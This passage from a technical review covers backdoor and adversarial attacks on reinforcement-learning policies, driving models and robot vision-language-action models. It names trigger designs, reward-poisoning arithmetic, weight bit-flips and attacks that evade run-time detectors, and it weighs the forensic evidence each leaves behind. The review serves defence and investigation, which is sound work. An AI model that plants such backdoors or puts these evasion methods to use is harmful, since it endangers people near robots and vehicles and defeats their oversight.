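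The theorem doesn't cover attackers who optimise training inputs against a secret key, tamper with the random numbers, or edit the weights directly. Kaneko cites a result by Paul Christiano and colleagues for the case where the attacker can choose the backdoored function and the defender has to recognise a trigger when it arrives. They show that this is possible for functions that are efficient to learn, but impossible in general for larger classes of function if a strong form of program scrambling called indistinguishability obfuscation exists.

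The theorem covers some reinforcement learning. Kaneko extends it to a pipeline in which poisoned comparisons between answers train a reward model, which then trains a policy. It does not cover an attacker who falsifies rewards while a robot acts in a simulator, because the theorem assumes independent draws from a fixed distribution, and in this case the policy's own actions determine which examples it collects.

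Attackers could realistically edit such policies directly. *Beyond Training-time Poisoning* (Vyas, Caron and colleagues, 2025) showed on Atari games that an attacker can backdoor a reinforcement-learning policy after training, without access to the training data. Kaneko's guarantee does not apply to a policy altered this way, and an investigator who found the training data clean would still have to establish who could have changed the model file between training and deployment.

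## Simulation experiments with poisoned training data

The proofs about poisoned data cover only linear systems, and those about hidden backdoors cover mostly small networks. For larger controllers, researchers poison a training set, train a controller on it and count how often the controller misbehaves, nearly always in simulation. The attacks' success rates depend on how much of the training the researchers let the attacker control and on what they count as a success.

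### Small edits to control recordings

The attacker in Digge and colleagues' theorem adds at least twice the current state to every recorded next state, and someone who knows the machine might well notice a change that large. Russo and Proutiere (2021) asked in *Poisoning Attacks against Data-Driven Control Methods (Extended version)* how much damage small edits can do.

Their designer uses virtual reference feedback tuning, which computes a controller from a single recording of a machine's inputs and outputs. The designer specifies how the closed loop should respond. The method uses the recorded outputs to calculate the error signal that such a loop would have produced, then chooses the controller settings that most closely reproduce the recorded inputs from that error.

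The attacker knows this method and has the recording, but has no model of the machine. The attacker's problem is an optimisation with the designer's own optimisation nested inside it:

$$\max_{u',\,y'} \ \mathcal{A}\big(K(u',y')\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|u'-u\| \le \delta_u, \quad \|y'-y\| \le \delta_y.$$

Here $u$ and $y$ are the genuine input and output records, $u'$ and $y'$ are the edited ones, and $K(u',y')$ is the controller the designer would compute from the edited records. $\mathcal{A}$ measures the damage, and the two limits keep the edits small. Such problems are hard to solve exactly, so the attack program improves the edits step by step and may stop at edits that are only locally the most damaging.

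Russo and Proutiere tested data poisoning on a simulated flexible transmission, a standard test problem, with 512 samples covering about 26 seconds. They measured each edit as a percentage of the size of the whole record and ran each setting 512 times. The designer excited the transmission with either random inputs or a single short pulse.

| Edit to inputs | Edit to outputs | Unstable loops, random inputs | Unstable loops, single pulse |
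|---|---|---|---|
| none | 5.7% | 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 3.7% | 34.4% | 13.9% |
| 10% | 5.7% | 75.2% | 0.8% |
| 20% | 1% | 0% | 47.1% |
| 20% | 5.7% | 88.9% | 1.6% |

Random noise did little harm by comparison, even when it changed the input record by 20%. The damage therefore depended on which edits were made, as well as on their size.

The inputs mattered most. When the attacker edited only the outputs, at most one loop in 512 became unstable at any setting. Russo and Proutiere conclude that designers should check the input data strictly. This is easy, because the designer can keep a separate copy. But this check would not stop the attack in the theorem, which leaves the inputs unchanged.

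In the pulse column, larger edits to the outputs surprisingly often made fewer loops unstable. This is probably because the attacker's objective $\mathcal{A}$ in this experiment was the designer's own error measure, and a controller can score badly on that measure and still be stable. An attacker who aimed directly at instability might therefore destabilize more loops than these figures show.

Russo and Proutiere also tried to push the controller's settings towards an attacker's target of three times their original values. The poisoned settings moved quickly towards the target, but the loop's response to a step change hardly differed from normal. In this experiment, degrading the controller was much easier than choosing its behaviour.

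### False readings while the controller runs

Some controllers, such as the DeePC controller described earlier, keep using data after the design is finished, matching their latest readings against a library of old recordings at every planning step. In *Online Poisoning Attacks Against Data-Driven Predictive Control*, Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2022) attacked the latest readings but not the library. They argue that live data rarely gets as much scrutiny as stored data, and that an attacker can disturb a sensor's surroundings even if the system encrypts its readings.

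The attacker's optimisation has the same nested form and searches for the small change to the last few readings that pushes the controller's plan closest to the attacker's preferred plan. In a simulated quadrotor, the controller planned one second ahead from the last six readings. It was meant to fly a circle, while the attacker tried to make it fly off in one direction. The optimised changes caused more than ten times the tracking error of random changes of the same size. A simpler simulated system, two masses joined by springs, was less sensitive.

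The attacker in this experiment knew every parameter of the controller, so the result is a worst case. Yu and colleagues call the attack poisoning, but in the terminology used so far, it is a crafted input, because nobody alters a stored record. An investigator who checked only the library would find nothing wrong. Detecting the attack would require comparing the live readings with an independent measurement of the aircraft's position.

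### How a false reward plants a trigger

Research on backdoor attacks, also called Trojan attacks, started with image classifiers. *TrojDRL* (2019) applied them to reinforcement learning on Atari games, and the earlier Trojan attacks it cites are all on classifiers.

An attacker who can intercept the observations, actions and rewards during training tampers with a small share of the steps. The attacker adds a trigger to the observation, such as a white patch in the corner of the screen, then raises the reward if the program takes the desired action and lowers it otherwise. In some attacks, the attacker also replaces the program's action with the desired one, because a program that never tries that action never receives the false reward. Over many such steps, the program learns to associate the trigger with the action, while the untouched steps still teach it the real task.

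The false reward has to outweigh the later rewards the program would otherwise earn. Suppose a delivery robot learns in a simulator, where a completed delivery earns 10 points one step after the robot passes a certain sign, and the discount factor is 0.9. The attacker wants the robot to open its gripper at the sign, and gives 1 point for opening it and −1 for anything else. Opening is worth 1 point, since a dropped parcel earns nothing afterwards. Holding on is worth −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8 points, so the robot learns to hold on and the attack fails.

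The attacker could offer 10 points for opening and −10 for holding on, which makes opening worth 10 and holding on worth −1. But rewards that large stand out in a training log, and the robot might start seeking out signs to collect them. A more careful attacker subtracts the estimated future reward from each false reward. Opening is then worth 1 and holding on is worth −1 − 9 + 9 = −1, so opening is worth 2 points more regardless of the reward for delivery. *SleeperNets* (2024) uses this kind of adjustment and claims that the attack is certain to succeed on any task in the limit of perfect training.

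The guarantee holds in the limit, so experiments are still needed, particularly to check whether the poisoned program does its normal job. *SleeperNets* measures this as a percentage of the score that an unpoisoned program achieves. Across several sizes and types of false reward, the poisoned programs kept at least 98.6% of the normal score on a simulated highway merge and at least 94.1% in a car-racing game. The racing scores varied by several points, so the small loss there may be due to chance.

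Vyas and colleagues compare what these attacks change. *SleeperNets* changes observations and rewards. *TrojDRL* and a later attack, BadRL, change both and sometimes actions too. Q-Incept, a successor to *SleeperNets*, changes all three. An investigator who saved only the observations from a training run would therefore miss much of the evidence.

All of these attackers need access to the training process while it runs. Other attacks poison stored recordings of past behaviour, from which a program can learn without acting itself. *TooBadRL* (2025) lists one such attack, BAFFLE, among its predecessors. These attacks need less access, because many people may handle the recordings before anyone trains on them.

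Vyas and colleagues also built their own attack, TrojanentRL, which replaces the rollout buffer with a malicious version. The buffer is library code that holds recent experience during training. The attack leaves the stored data and the training script unchanged. When the malicious buffer detects a white patch in the corner of an image, it alters what the program learns from. Retraining from scratch with the same library does not help, because the new model learns through the same buffer. The tampering may leave no false record on disk, since the buffer holds its contents only during training.

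### When an opponent's move is the trigger

An attacker has to alter what the victim observes to trigger most of these backdoors, which is easy in an Atari game but harder on a road. Wang, Javed and colleagues (2021) point out in *BACKDOORL* that an attacker can drive a car into a camera's view but cannot make a landmark disappear. They therefore used an opponent's behaviour as the trigger.

In this scenario, the attacker is the developer who supplies the policy. The developer first trains a program to lose as quickly as possible by rewarding it for failure and penalising every extra step. The developer then records games in which a competent player faces normal opponents, and games in which the player switches to the losing program once an opponent makes the trigger move. A single neural network learns to imitate both kinds of games. The network's memory lets it keep losing after the trigger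 move ends, but the memory fades, so it has to lose quickly.

Wang and colleagues tested poisoned training data on simulated walking figures in four two-player contests. The trigger was an opponent briefly standing still, usually at the start.

| Contest | Wins, two clean players | Wins, backdoored player without trigger | Wins, backdoored player with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run to Goal (four-legged) | 51.0% | 49.9% | 23.8% |
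| Run to Goal (two-legged) | 47.4% | 47.1% | 9.9% |
| You Shall Not Pass | 49.5% | 49.9% | 17.0% |
| Sumo | 35.5% | 28.1% | 10.9% |

Without the trigger, the backdoored player performed almost normally in every contest except Sumo, where its win rate was about seven percentage points lower. With the trigger, it won far less often in every contest, but it didn't always lose. In the two-legged race, its loss rate fell from 52.2% to 20.8%, and 69.3% of the games ended in ties.

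These attacks required poisoning a large share of the training data. In the four-legged race, poisoning 10% of the training games reduced the player's win rate only to 44.2%, and poisoning 40% reduced it to 26.0%. Longer pauses were more effective but easier to notice. The player won 40.9% of those races with a pause of 5 steps and 5.0% with a pause of 100 steps.

A video of such a match would show only that the opponent hesitated. To establish that the hesitation caused the defeat, an investigator would need access to the policy and would have to run the same match many times, with and without the hesitation. A single pair of matches would be weak evidence, because even clean players lose about half the time.

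### Robot models trained on poisoned demonstrations

*TMT* showed three backdoors on the two-can task. BadVLA makes the robot fail, GoBA uses the "toxic box" to redirect it, and DropVLA makes the gripper open. *AttackVLA* introduced a fourth, BackdoorVLA, which makes the robot carry out a long sequence of movements chosen by the attacker.

The attacks also need different access. For GoBA and DropVLA, the attacker only has to change demonstrations. For BadVLA, the attacker has to control the training, because it uses a special procedure that pushes the model's internal representations of triggered and normal images apart. A search through the demonstrations might therefore miss BadVLA in a supplier's model.

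*AttackVLA* tested BadVLA, BackdoorVLA and TabVLA under the same conditions. TabVLA has the same triggers and the same effect on the gripper as DropVLA, and is probably the same attack under an earlier name. The tests used three models, OpenVLA, SpatialVLA and π0-fast, on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark in which a robot arm moves objects around on a table. LIBERO has four sets of ten tasks, and the table gives the average success over the four sets. *AttackVLA* used a poisoning rate of 4% for all the backdoors.

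| Attack and trigger | What counts as success | OpenVLA | SpatialVLA | π0-fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadVLA, patch added to the image | The task fails | 100% | 99.5% | 98.8% |
| BadVLA, red mug in the scene | The task fails | 98.1% | 98.3% | 98.7% |
| TabVLA, red dot added to the image | The arm stays static | 97.0% | 73.8% | 94.0% |
| TabVLA, the word "carefully" in the instruction | The arm stays static | 94.5% | 95.0% | 95.3% |
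| BackdoorVLA, object and phrase together | The arm performs the chosen sequence | 75.4% | 51.6% | 48.2% |

These numbers measure different things. BadVLA's measure counts every failed task as a successful attack, including tasks the robot would have failed anyway. On the hardest set of tasks, a SpatialVLA model carrying the BackdoorVLA backdoor completed only 19% of its tasks with no trigger present, so it would score 81% by BadVLA's measure even with no trigger. *AttackVLA* acknowledges the problem and calls for better evaluation. TabVLA's measure is also strange, because an attack can open a gripper without keeping the arm still.

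BackdoorVLA scored lower because its test was much stricter, requiring the robot to reproduce the chosen sequence exactly. Its success rate ranged from 81.5% on the task set that varies the objects to 28.1% on the hardest set. *AttackVLA* attributes the low rate on the hardest set to its diverse tasks and few demonstrations, which meant the poisoned examples could not cover all the variations.

Across the three models, BackdoorVLA succeeded 66.7% of the time with the phrase alone, 46.2% with the object alone and 58.4% with both. Adding the object to the phrase weakened the attack, perhaps because the two signals interfere during training. For investigators, saved instructions may therefore matter as much as saved video. If the delivery company in the earlier example kept the camera footage but not the wording of each command, it could lose its record of the more effective part of such a trigger.

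*AttackVLA* also tested three of the attacks, one of them a crafted input, in 200 trials on a real seven-joint Franka arm running π0-fast. The normal task was to put a blue cup on a plate. BackdoorVLA's triggers, a blue cube and a phrase, were meant to make the arm put a piece of fried chicken in the rubbish or on the plate instead. The arm did so in 50% of triggered trials on average, and completed its normal task in 60% of clean trials. TabVLA succeeded in 20% of trials, compared with 93% or more on the same model in simulation. Simulated success rates therefore seem a poor guide to how physical robots behave, though a 50% success rate is still high for a robot in a kitchen.

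Results also vary between laboratories. In *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off*, Syeda and Elmahallawy (2026) rebuilt several of these attacks on SmolVLA, a smaller model with 450 million parameters, using recordings from a low-cost arm called the SO-100. BadVLA succeeded on 82% of the test frames from one dataset but only 38% from the other, even though 20% of the demonstrations were poisoned. SilentDrift, an attack that makes the arm drift off course, failed completely at a dose of 2%. The failure may reflect the rebuilt version or the new model more than the original attack. Either way, a published success rate is specific to the model, dataset and dose tested.

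### Triggers in the robot's own joints

A robot's policy usually receives the robot's joint angles along with the camera images. The State Backdoor, an attack by Guo and colleagues that Syeda and Elmahallawy rebuilt, hides its trigger in the joint angles. The attacker picks a pose slightly offset from the arm's normal starting pose and creates poisoned demonstrations that pair joint readings of that pose with the actions the attacker wants. The trained model behaves normally until it receives those joint readings.

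In Syeda and Elmahallawy's version, with 20% of the demonstrations poisoned, the attack worked on 86% of test frames for a cube-sorting task and 74% for a pick-and-place task. The model responded normally to 99% of clean frames. Each test compared the model's output with the attacker's target on 100 separate recorded frames, so the tests did not establish that a robot would fail the task in a closed loop.

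The attack does not require altering the camera images, so a camera-only log would not reveal the trigger. At most, the log might show the arm starting a few degrees from its usual position, which would look like ordinary variation.

Joint data would help only if the right readings were logged. In this experiment, the policy received the same triggered pose at every step of a poisoned run, regardless of the arm's actual position. On a real robot, the arm would move while the joint readings reaching the policy stayed frozen. An investigator could spot the mismatch at once by comparing a motor log, which would show normal movement, with a log of the policy's inputs, which would show none. With only one of these logs, the investigator might easily miss it. There would be no mismatch if the attacker only placed the arm in the unusual pose at the start, but the experiment did not test whether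 that weaker attack works.

Syeda and Elmahallawy also built backdoors that need several signals at once. In one design, the joint trigger works only if the instruction contains a certain word, and a different word cancels the attack even when the joint trigger is present. The backdoor activated on 66% to 67% of test frames with the first word and on none with the second. Investigators who replayed the robot's pose and camera images with a slightly different instruction would see normal behaviour and might wrongly clear the model.

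### Backdoors without poisoned records

An attacker can also plant a backdoor after training by changing the model's weights. Vyas and colleagues did this on Atari games. In *FlipVLA*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) flipped 68 bits in each of two VLAs, which gave attack success rates of 90% to 100% and lowered success on clean tasks by at most 1.5 percentage points. This leaves no poisoned training records to find, so an investigator has to compare the deployed weights with a trusted copy.

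### Getting the data in, and how much of it

In all these experiments, the researchers put the poisoned data into the training set themselves. An outside attacker would first have to get it there, and simulation can't show how hard that is. Vyas and colleagues point to real cases in which attackers slipped malicious code into widely used software packages, but they cite no case in which anyone used this route to plant a backdoor in a reinforcement-learning system.

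*AttackVLA* converts a few demonstrations from every task, which is realistic for an insider or a careless data supplier. Someone who uploads recordings to a shared collection would probably control only a few tasks. The poisoned demonstrations also look odd on inspection. The instruction describes one task while the recorded actions carry out another, and in the joint-state attack, the joint readings stay constant while the arm moves. A simple automatic check could catch either problem, but none of the experiments included a curator who was trying to keep bad data out.

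The dose is just as uncertain. *AttackVLA* varied BackdoorVLA's poisoning rate and got these average success rates:

| Poisoned demonstrations | OpenVLA | SpatialVLA | π0-fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 61.1% | 51.1% | 28.1% |
| 4% | 75.4% | 51.6% | 43.2% |
| 10% | 75.7% | 62.7% | 41.4% |

The 43.2% for π0-fast differs from the 48.2% in the comparison above, and *AttackVLA* does not explain why. More poisoned data generally helped the attack, but not steadily. On one set of tasks, OpenVLA's rate rose from 92% to 100% and then dropped to 84.9%.

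The experiments varied the share of poisoned demonstrations within data sets of fixed size, so they can't show whether an attack's success depends on the share or the number. The percentages therefore can't simply be carried over to larger training sets. In a set of 500 demonstrations, 4% is 20, but in a collection of a million it is 40,000, and a contributor who uploaded that many would be hard to overlook. If 20 were enough even in the larger collection, the attack would be far easier and the poisoned records far harder to find.

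Large models also go through several rounds of training, and a backdoor planted early has to survive the later ones. *AttackVLA* found that BackdoorVLA's success rose with more training and then declined, probably because the model came to rely more on the clean data. Wang and colleagues tried to remove their backdoor by training the poisoned players further on 1,000 clean games. With the trigger present, their win rates rose by 7 to 15 points in three contests and fell by 5 points in the two-legged race. Another 500 passes through the clean games changed almost nothing. Wang and colleagues suggest that clean games rarely contain the trigger move, so the extra training strengthens the winning behaviour without erasing the losing one.

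## Simulation experiments with crafted inputs

An attacker can make a trained policy fail by changing what it observes, without touching the training data. The false quadrotor readings that Yu and colleagues computed are one example, aimed at a controller that plans from recordings. Most of the other research concerns neural networks in video games, simulated robots and driving simulators, where researchers can alter any pixel and replay the same moment as often as they like, neither of which an attacker on a real road can do.

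### Computing a small change

Training a neural network involves calculating how a small change in each weight would change the network's error. An attacker with a copy of the network can run the same calculation on the input instead, and so learn how each number in an observation affects the chosen action. The simplest attack of this kind, the fast gradient sign method, adds

$$r = \epsilon \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x\, \ell(f(x), a)\big)$$

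to the observation $x$. Here $f$ is the network, $a$ is the action it would normally choose, and the loss $\ell$ grows as the network moves away from that action. Each number in the observation goes up or down by $\epsilon$, whichever raises the loss.

A program that plays Atari games typically receives four successive images of 84 × 84 grey pixels, or 28,224 numbers between 0 and 1. With $\epsilon = 0.01$, no pixel changes by more than about 2.5 of the 255 brightness levels. Suppose each pixel had the same small influence $g$ on the score of the correct action, and the effects added up. The crafted change would lower that score by 28,224 × 0.01 × $g$, or about 282$g$. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically shift the score by about 1.7$g$. A policy can therefore tolerate random noise and still fail under a crafted change too small to see.

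Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, extended crafted-input attacks from image classifiers to reinforcement learning. Performance dropped significantly on every task and with every training algorithm they tried, even when the changes to the input were too small to interfere with human perception. They tested attackers with and without access to the policy's internals.

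Chernikova, Oprea and colleagues (2019), in *Are Self-Driving Cars Secure?*, attacked two networks by altering single road photographs. They trained the networks on 33,608 images from a public competition. In one test, the networks sorted each image into left, straight or right, and the attack searched for the smallest change that would produce a wrong direction chosen by the attacker. On the smaller network, every attempt succeeded with a change of L2 size 0.82 (the square root of the sum of the squared changes). Spread evenly over the 49,152 values in a 128 × 128 colour image, that is 0.0037 per value, less than one brightness level.

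The larger network needed a change of 121.01, which the paper attributes to its greater complexity. But if both figures use pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, a change of that size would alter a typical pixel by more than half its full range, which hardly fits the paper's remark that the altered images look very similar to the originals. Part of the gap between the two figures may come from a difference in scale, so the gap is weak evidence that larger networks are safer.

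In another test, the smaller network predicted the steering angle itself. The attack multiplied the squared error by 69 on the worst of 100 images and by 2.43 on the median image, so the angle error grew by factors of about 8.3 and 1.6. In the paper's example, the predicted angle moved from −4.25 to −2.25 degrees.

Chernikova and colleagues did not simulate a moving car, so their experiments had no feedback that could correct the errors or add to them. Their direction attack also took about 5 seconds per image on the smaller network and 25 seconds on the larger one, which is far too slow for a moving car.

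### Attacking a whole rollout

In a closed loop, the attacker cares about where the machine ends up. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (2020) put this problem in a standard form, the state-adversarial Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process describes a task by its states, actions, transition probabilities, rewards and discount factor $\gamma$. The state-adversarial version adds an adversary $\nu$ and, for each true state $s$, a set $B(s)$ of false observations the adversary may present. The policy chooses its action from the false observation, as $\pi(a \mid \nu(s))$, but the next state depends on the true state, so shifting a car's camera image by half a metre does not itself move the car.

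The attacker looks for the $\nu$ that minimizes the expected total $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$, which the controller was trained to maximize.

In the ordinary setting, one fixed rule is best from every starting state, but under attack such a rule may not exist. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) cites this as the main finding of the earlier paper.

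In a small example, a delivery robot must turn left at junctions marked L and right at junctions marked R, and earns one point for each correct turn. An attacker can make either sign look like the other.

| Robot's rule | Points at an L junction | Points at an R junction |
|---|---|---|
| Obey the sign | 0 | 0 |
| Always turn left | 1 | 0 |
| Always turn right | 0 | 1 |
| Toss a coin | 0.5 on average | 0.5 on average |

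No rule does best at both junctions, so the designer has to decide which losses to accept. A robot that also remembered its route might do better, because it would have evidence the attacker could not swap.

Choosing the most disruptive change at each step does not necessarily produce the worst rollout. Qiaoben, Ying and colleagues (2021) prove this with small grid worlds in *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Suppose the worst outcome for the delivery robot is rolling into a canal on the far side of a bridge that its normal route crosses. An attack that forces a wrong turn at every step keeps the robot away from the bridge and so out of the canal. The attacker would do more harm by waiting until the robot had crossed.

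Qiaoben and colleagues split their attack into two stages. The attacker first trains a "deceptive policy" that earns as little reward as possible, then computes changes to the observations that make the victim act like that policy. In most of their Atari games and simulated robot tasks, this attack lowered the victim's reward more than the attacks they compared it with.

An attacker can also save effort by acting only at vulnerable moments. Many training methods produce both a policy and a value function, which estimates future reward. In *Defending Observation Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Detection and Denoising*, Xiong, Eappen and colleagues (2022) simulated an attacker who altered an observation only when that estimate dropped below a threshold, for example because a running robot was about to fall.

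### Attacks fast enough to use

An Atari game shows 60 frames per second, which leaves an attacker about 16 milliseconds per frame. The fast gradient sign method needs only one or two milliseconds, but it computes its change from all four images together, and by the time the fourth arrives, the program has already stored the other three. To change those, the attacker would have to rewrite the program's memory, and anyone who can do that doesn't need crafted inputs.

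Tekgul and Marchal (2021), in *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, used one recorded game and a copy of the victim's network to compute in advance a pattern that works on almost any frame. The most effective version took between 11 and 42 seconds to prepare for Pong, depending on the victim, and 0.027 milliseconds to add to an incoming frame.

With no pixel changed by more than 0.01, the attacks wiped out the scores of every program tested on three games, apart from one that played Freeway. One Pong program went from winning every game 21–0 to losing every game by the same score. Simulated walking robots were harder to attack and needed changes of about 0.2. The attack on them lowered the value function's estimate, which does not always make the policy choose a worse action.

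### Attacking through behaviour

In the poisoning experiments, an opponent's pause triggered a backdoor. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) tested whether an opponent's behaviour could also defeat a policy without a backdoor.

The victims were simulated robots that had learned two-player contests by playing against older copies of their opponents for 680 to 1,360 million steps. The attacker trained a new opponent against a fixed victim for 20 million steps, less than 3% as many, and rewarded it only for winning. The attacker could observe the victim's actions but not its weights. Training the opponent took about eight hours on four processor cores. Keeping the victim fixed is realistic because developers of safety-critical systems normally validate a model and then freeze it.

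In one contest, a humanoid runner has to get past a humanoid blocker. The attacker's blocker stayed on the ground in a contorted position, and the runner fell over without any contact between them. This blocker won 86% of matches, compared with 47% for a normal blocker.

To test whether the blocker's posture caused the falls, Gleave and colleagues hid it from the runner by fixing that part of the runner's observation at a typical starting value.

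| Runner | Wins for a normal blocker | Wins for the attacker's blocker |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 47% | 86% |
| Unable to see the blocker's position | 78% | 1% |
| Retrained against both blockers | 57% | about 10% |

The blindfolded runner did worse against a normal opponent but almost always beat the attacker's blocker. Opponents that moved at random or did not move at all won less than 1% of these matches, so unusual behavior alone was not enough to win.

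The attack was less reliable in sumo wrestling. A player who falls over loses, so the attacker's humanoid learned to kneel in the centre of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of matches while trying to tackle it, but the attacker won only 62% and 45% of matches against two others, less than a normal opponent did. It did worse still in a version with four-legged robots. Gleave and colleagues suggest that the attack weakens when the opponent's body supplies fewer of the victim's observations. The four-legged body supplied 15 numbers, compared with 24 for the humanoid.

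They also recorded the activity inside each victim's network and fitted a statistical model to the activity during normal matches. Under this model, attacker-controlled opponents produced the least likely activity, slightly less likely than that produced by random opponents. This suggests that a monitor could detect such attacks from inside the network. However, in humanoid sumo, two normal opponents that the model had not seen produced activity as unlikely as the random opponent did, so an alarm based on this model would also go off when the victim met unfamiliar normal opponents.

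Retraining helped against the opponent used in the retraining. But when the attacker trained a new opponent against a retrained runner, the new opponent won at least as often as the first had. It used a different method, lying on the ground and tripping the runner. Gleave and colleagues take this change as a sign that retraining had removed the confusion, and propose retraining on a larger scale.

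The best Go programs are far stronger than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained opponents that beat one of these programs, KataGo, in more than 97% of games when KataGo ran at superhuman settings. The opponents play Go poorly but win by luring KataGo into serious blunders. The same attack works on other strong Go programs without further training, and human experts can learn to use it to beat these programs without a computer's help. Versions of KataGo that had trained against the attack still had the weakness.

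Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tried three defences: training the program on hand-made examples of the dangerous positions, training it repeatedly against new attackers, and changing the network's architecture. Some of the defences stopped the attacks already known, but newly trained attackers beat all three. Most of the reliable new attacks were again "cyclic", a type that exploits ring-shaped groups of stones, so repeated retraining had not fixed even a known weakness. Go should be an easy case because its programs are very strong, its rules are fixed and every game has an opponent, advantages that a robot in a street lacks.

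### Disturbed cameras and altered instructions

*AD²* (Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) describes closed-loop attacks in the CARLA driving simulator on Transfuser and Interfuser, two models that turn sensor data directly into driving commands. The attacker could neither query the models nor see their parameters, and disturbed only the cameras, not the laser scanner or other sensors. One disturbance imitated sound waves that shake a camera's image stabiliser and blur the picture. Another imitated electromagnetic interference, which adds coloured strips to the picture. A third added faint "ghost objects" to the digital image.

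The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty for each offence, such as 0.6 for hitting another vehicle or 0.7 for running a red light. A car that completes the route but hits one vehicle therefore scores 60.

| Camera disturbance | Transfuser | Interfuser |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 74.2 |
| Blur, every frame | 0.1 | 1.5 |
| Blur, every 4th frame | 18 | 26.1 |
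| Blur, every 11th frame | 36 | 70 |
| Severe interference, every frame | 0.3 | 60 |
| Severe interference, every 4th frame | 100 | 12.6 |
| Severe interference, every 11th frame | 21.6 | 100 |

Continuous blur clearly ruined both models' driving. Transfuser strayed an average of 1.5 metres from the lane centre and Interfuser 5.1 metres. The interference results are erratic, and Sahu and colleagues suggest that they depend largely on whether a coloured strip covers something important. All the scores come from one route of 1,130 metres, on which a single collision lowers the score by 40 points, so most of the smaller differences mean little. Interfuser scored higher under some attacks than without one, because without an attack it drove so cautiously that it ran out of time.

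Crafted inputs can attack VLAs through words as well as images. An attacker with a copy of the model can optimise the colours of one image patch to make the predicted movement as wrong as possible. Words can't be changed by small amounts, so an attack on the instruction has to swap or add words and keep the changes that disturb the robot most. If the model outputs a chunk of actions, a single altered image or sentence can spoil all of them.

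The harm from an attack that only freezes the robot depends on the machine, because a robot arm at a kitchen table can stop safely but a car in fast traffic cannot.

### Checking inputs at run time

A monitor could look for altered observations while the machine runs. Sahu and colleagues' detector compares overlapping images from three cameras, and each image with the previous one, then labels the frame as clean or as one of the three disturbances. Xiong and colleagues trained a network to reproduce normal sequences of observations, and a poor reproduction raises an alarm. A second network, the denoiser, then estimates the true observation, and the policy acts on that estimate. Tekgul and Marchal's detector, AD³, ignores the observations and checks the policy's actions for unusual sequences.

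| Check | Detection rate | False alarms | Did the attacker know of the check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tekgul and Marchal, game programs | 100% of attacked games in Pong, as low as 50% in one Freeway test | None in Pong; 3 in 10 alarms false in one Breakout test | No |
| Xiong and colleagues, simulated robots | More than 96% of altered observations | At most 5% of clean observations when there was no attack | No, but a separate test measured the reward under an attacker who did |
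| Sahu and colleagues, simulated driving | 100% of altered frames | None in 1,780 clean frames | No |

Despite its perfect driving result, the detector might miss a disturbance left out of its training. It was trained on the same three disturbances used in the test, though on a different route. Anomaly detectors trained only on clean images recognised the blur but could not reliably separate the ghost objects or the interference from normal frames.

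Zero false alarms in 1,780 frames is also compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.17%. The simulated cameras record 20 frames per second, or 72,000 an hour, so a car could have around 120 false alarms an hour. That would matter a great deal if each alarm made the car stop.

False alarms do less harm in the robot study, because the denoiser only replaces one observation with an estimate. A defended humanoid robot scored 5,438 with no attack and between 4,042 and 5,130 under four kinds of attack. Without the defence, the same attacks cut its score to between 420 and 585. But an investigator later reading the alarm log of a 1,000-step rollout might find up to 50 false alarms.

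Xiong and colleagues also tested an attacker who had full access to the detector and the denoiser and tried to fool both along with the policy. The robot's reward fell by a further 28% in the worst case but rose in others, once by 63%. An attacker who knows about a defence can still use the original attack, so a well-designed informed attack should never do worse. The increases suggest that this attack was far from the strongest possible, and that 28% is a minimum estimate of the damage.

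Tekgul and Marchal acknowledge that an attacker who knew about AD³'s check could probably evade it, though the attack would then be somewhat less effective. Sahu and colleagues leave informed attackers to future work, arguing that such attackers would need acoustic or electromagnetic signals too precise to produce easily.

### What remains in the stored observations

An investigator's findings depend on where the system made its recording between the sensor and the policy. Tekgul and Marchal added their pattern after the software had shrunk each frame and turned it grey, so the program's memory held altered frames, but a recording taken directly from the screen would have been clean. An investigator with both could shrink and grey the clean frames in the same way, then subtract them from the altered ones to recover the pattern. A pattern computed in advance would appear identically in every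 attacked frame, which would be hard to explain as a fault. An investigator with only the altered frames could easily miss a change of two or three brightness levels, and video compression might erase it.

The steering attack would leave a similar mismatch between the image the camera captured and the one the steering network received. It would probably leave other evidence too, because Chernikova and colleagues assume the attacker already controls one of the car's electronic control units and uses it to send false camera messages. By the definitions used here, that is direct intrusion as well as a crafted input, so investigators would also need to examine the control unit.

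Sound waves and electromagnetic interference corrupt the camera image before any software receives it, so no clean copy exists. The stored frames would show blur or coloured strips, which could also come from vibration or a loose cable. An investigator could compare them with the laser scanner's data, which would show the road as it was, but couldn't tell from that comparison whether the camera was attacked or broken.

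Logs that keep only some frames can miss brief attacks. If an attacker disturbs every 11th frame at 20 frames per second, a log that saves one frame per second will record a disturbed frame only once every 11 seconds. An attacker who waits for vulnerable moments may leave even fewer disturbed frames in the log.

An altered instruction is easy to read afterwards if the system saved the exact wording. A patch should be visible in the saved frames, but its appearance may not reveal its purpose.

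Attacks through an opponent's behaviour leave no false observations. The runner's records would correctly show a blocker lying on the ground. A Go program's game record is complete, so anyone with the program can replay the moves and look for the blunder. For a robot, the investigator can repeat the encounter in simulation, as with the hesitation trigger, and hide the opponent's position in half of the runs, which is the test that Gleave and colleagues used.

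## Tests on physical machines and commercial vehicles

To use a crafted input on a real road, an attacker has to print, project or hold up something that the vehicle's sensors can pick up clearly enough and for long enough. Researchers have tested such attacks on vehicles ranging from small research robots to cars on sale to the public. Some attacks worked every time, while others that had worked well against research models failed on nearly every car.

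### What an input has to survive

A car travelling at 50 km/h covers 50 metres in 3.6 seconds. A camera taking 30 frames a second captures about 108 images of a roadside sign in that time. The sign is tiny in the first image, and large and off to one side in the last. Sunlight, the printer's colours and camera noise also change how any pattern on the sign looks in the images, so attackers usually compute a single pattern that works on average over many simulated views.

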